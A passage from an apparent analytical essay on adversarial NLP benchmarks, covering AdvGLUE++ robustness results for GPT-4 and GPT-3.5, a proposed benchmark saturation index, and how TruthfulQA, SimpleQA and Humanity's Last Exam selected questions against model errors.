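GPT-4's average score was 15 to 23 points lower on new attacks than on AdvGLUE's old items. GPT-3.5's fell from 67.4% to between 49.2% and 59.7%. Both models therefore looked much more robust on the old items, although the attack programs were mostly of the same kind. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on every version, but its lead shrank from about 11 points on the old items to between 4 and 9 on the new ones. Attacking GPT-4 directly might have exposed still more errors, since the programs targeted much weaker models.

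GPT-4 did better on the new sentiment attacks than on the old ones. All of the drop in its average score comes from tasks that compare two texts, and some of those scores are suspiciously low. On QQP, where guessing gives about 50%, GPT-4's answers differed from the official labels on more than three quarters of the items built against Alpaca, after matching them on 92% of the old items. Changing a single word can easily make two equivalent questions differ in meaning, or two different questions equivalent, which would make the official label wrong.

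Such spoiled items were common in the original AdvGLUE until people removed them. If many remained in AdvGLUE++, GPT-4 was more robust than these averages indicate. The sentiment scores are consistent with this, because swapping a word is less likely to reverse the tone of a whole review. The comparison is good evidence that scores on old attacks do not predict scores on new ones, but it gives a poor estimate of how far robustness fell short.

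Similarly, in the live Dynabench experiment, training that doubled RoBERTa's score on a published adversarial test made the model only slightly harder for people to fool.

### A saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure saturation in the same way for 60 language tests, including ANLI, GLUE, SuperGLUE, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Their index compares the gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with an estimate of the noise:

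S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^0.5 ]

S is near 1 when the top five models' scores are close together and near 0 when they are far apart. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The estimated noise is 3.4 points, so R is about 0.30 and S is 0.92, which counts as very high saturation.

A normal standard error would divide by n, the number of test items, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by n^0.5 so that a few enormous tests do not dominate the results. This makes the index much less sensitive to differences between models than an ordinary significance test. ANLI's 3,200 items, for example, count as only about 57. If the best models scored around 75%, a gap of almost 5 points between first and fifth place would still count as high saturation, although it would be more than four ordinary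 standard errors wide.

The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call a test "stagnated" when the leading models have similar scores below the ceiling, but the formula gives such a test the same value as one where they have similar scores near it. LiveBench, whose developers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 with top scores around 79%. A high value for ANLI could therefore mean either that models had mastered it or that only a few similar models had recent scores.

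Nearly half of the 60 tests were saturated by this measure. Older tests were more saturated, as were smaller ones. Both effects remained when the researchers considered several properties at once. Keeping the answers private made no reliable difference, but only four of the tests had private answers, so that finding is weak.

Akhtar and colleagues also suggest that adversarial or continually updated collection helps a test resist saturation, naming Dynabench as an example. Their own figures give this little support, because Dynabench is not one of the 60 tests, and both of the regularly updated tests in their worked examples, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, have high saturation values. New questions can prevent memorisation without making the leading models easier to tell apart.

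### The same rule applied to later models

After interest in ANLI faded, developers kept using the mistakes of current models to select questions. TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam all did this, though in different ways.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA* to find questions on which models repeat popular misconceptions. They tried candidate questions on GPT-3 and dropped most of those it consistently got right, leaving 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model, using what they had learned about its mistakes. The best model they tested gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

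*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one clear answer each. Writers directed by OpenAI produced the questions. They saw four answers to each question from OpenAI models and could keep it only if at least one answer was wrong. This rule is much looser than ANLI's, since the other three answers could be right.

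Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used several companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as adversaries for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 specialist questions. A question with a short written answer qualified only if every model it was tried on got it wrong. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to expert review.

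| Test | Adversary | First scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (2021) | GPT-3 | Best model 58% | Top model about 91% |
| SimpleQA (2024) | OpenAI models | GPT-4o 38%, o1-preview 43% | High, especially with web search |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Models from several companies | All under 10% | Top model about 38% |

The later scores for TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam are calculated from the score gaps and noise estimates that Akhtar and colleagues published. On TruthfulQA, the top five models were within 6.7 points of each other, with a standard error of 8.63, which implies scores from about 84% to 91%. For Humanity's Last Exam, the figures fit either 26% to 38% or 62% to 74%, and the lower range matches the leaderboards of late 2025. Models released since then have probably done better. The saturation index was 0.55 for TruthfulQA and 0.22 for Humanity's Last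 Exam.

TruthfulQA scores need particular care because researchers use several versions of the test. The 58% is for written answers, while many later scores come from multiple choice. On a multiple-choice version, Liu and colleagues report 40.3% for the smallest GPT-2 and 38.0% for the largest, which agrees with the original finding that bigger models tended to be less truthful. The trend reverses in the newer Qwen3 series, where scores rise from 40.7% for the smallest model to 54.7% for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. The pattern was real in the models of 2021, but it does not hold for every later model.

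SimpleQA is an exception to the usual disadvantage of models that a test was designed to fool. GPT-4o, the kind of model it targeted, answered 38% of the questions correctly, compared with 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude declined to answer about a third of the questions, which GPT-4o almost never did. A loose selection rule and a difference in willingness to guess can therefore outweigh the disadvantage. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) later used SimpleQA as an example of a question-answering test with high top scores but relatively little saturation. A model with access to a search engine can look up most of the answers, so high scores don't necessarily show that models remember more facts.

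Humanity's Last Exam had the strictest selection rule and shows the usual drawback most clearly. At its release, DeepSeek-R1, which had not been an adversary, scored 9.4% on the text questions and o1 scored 9.1% on the full set, a difference too small to rank them. Selecting questions that models fail also favors questions with wrong answer keys, as it favored wrong labels in the earlier tests. Experts had reviewed the questions, but the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions.
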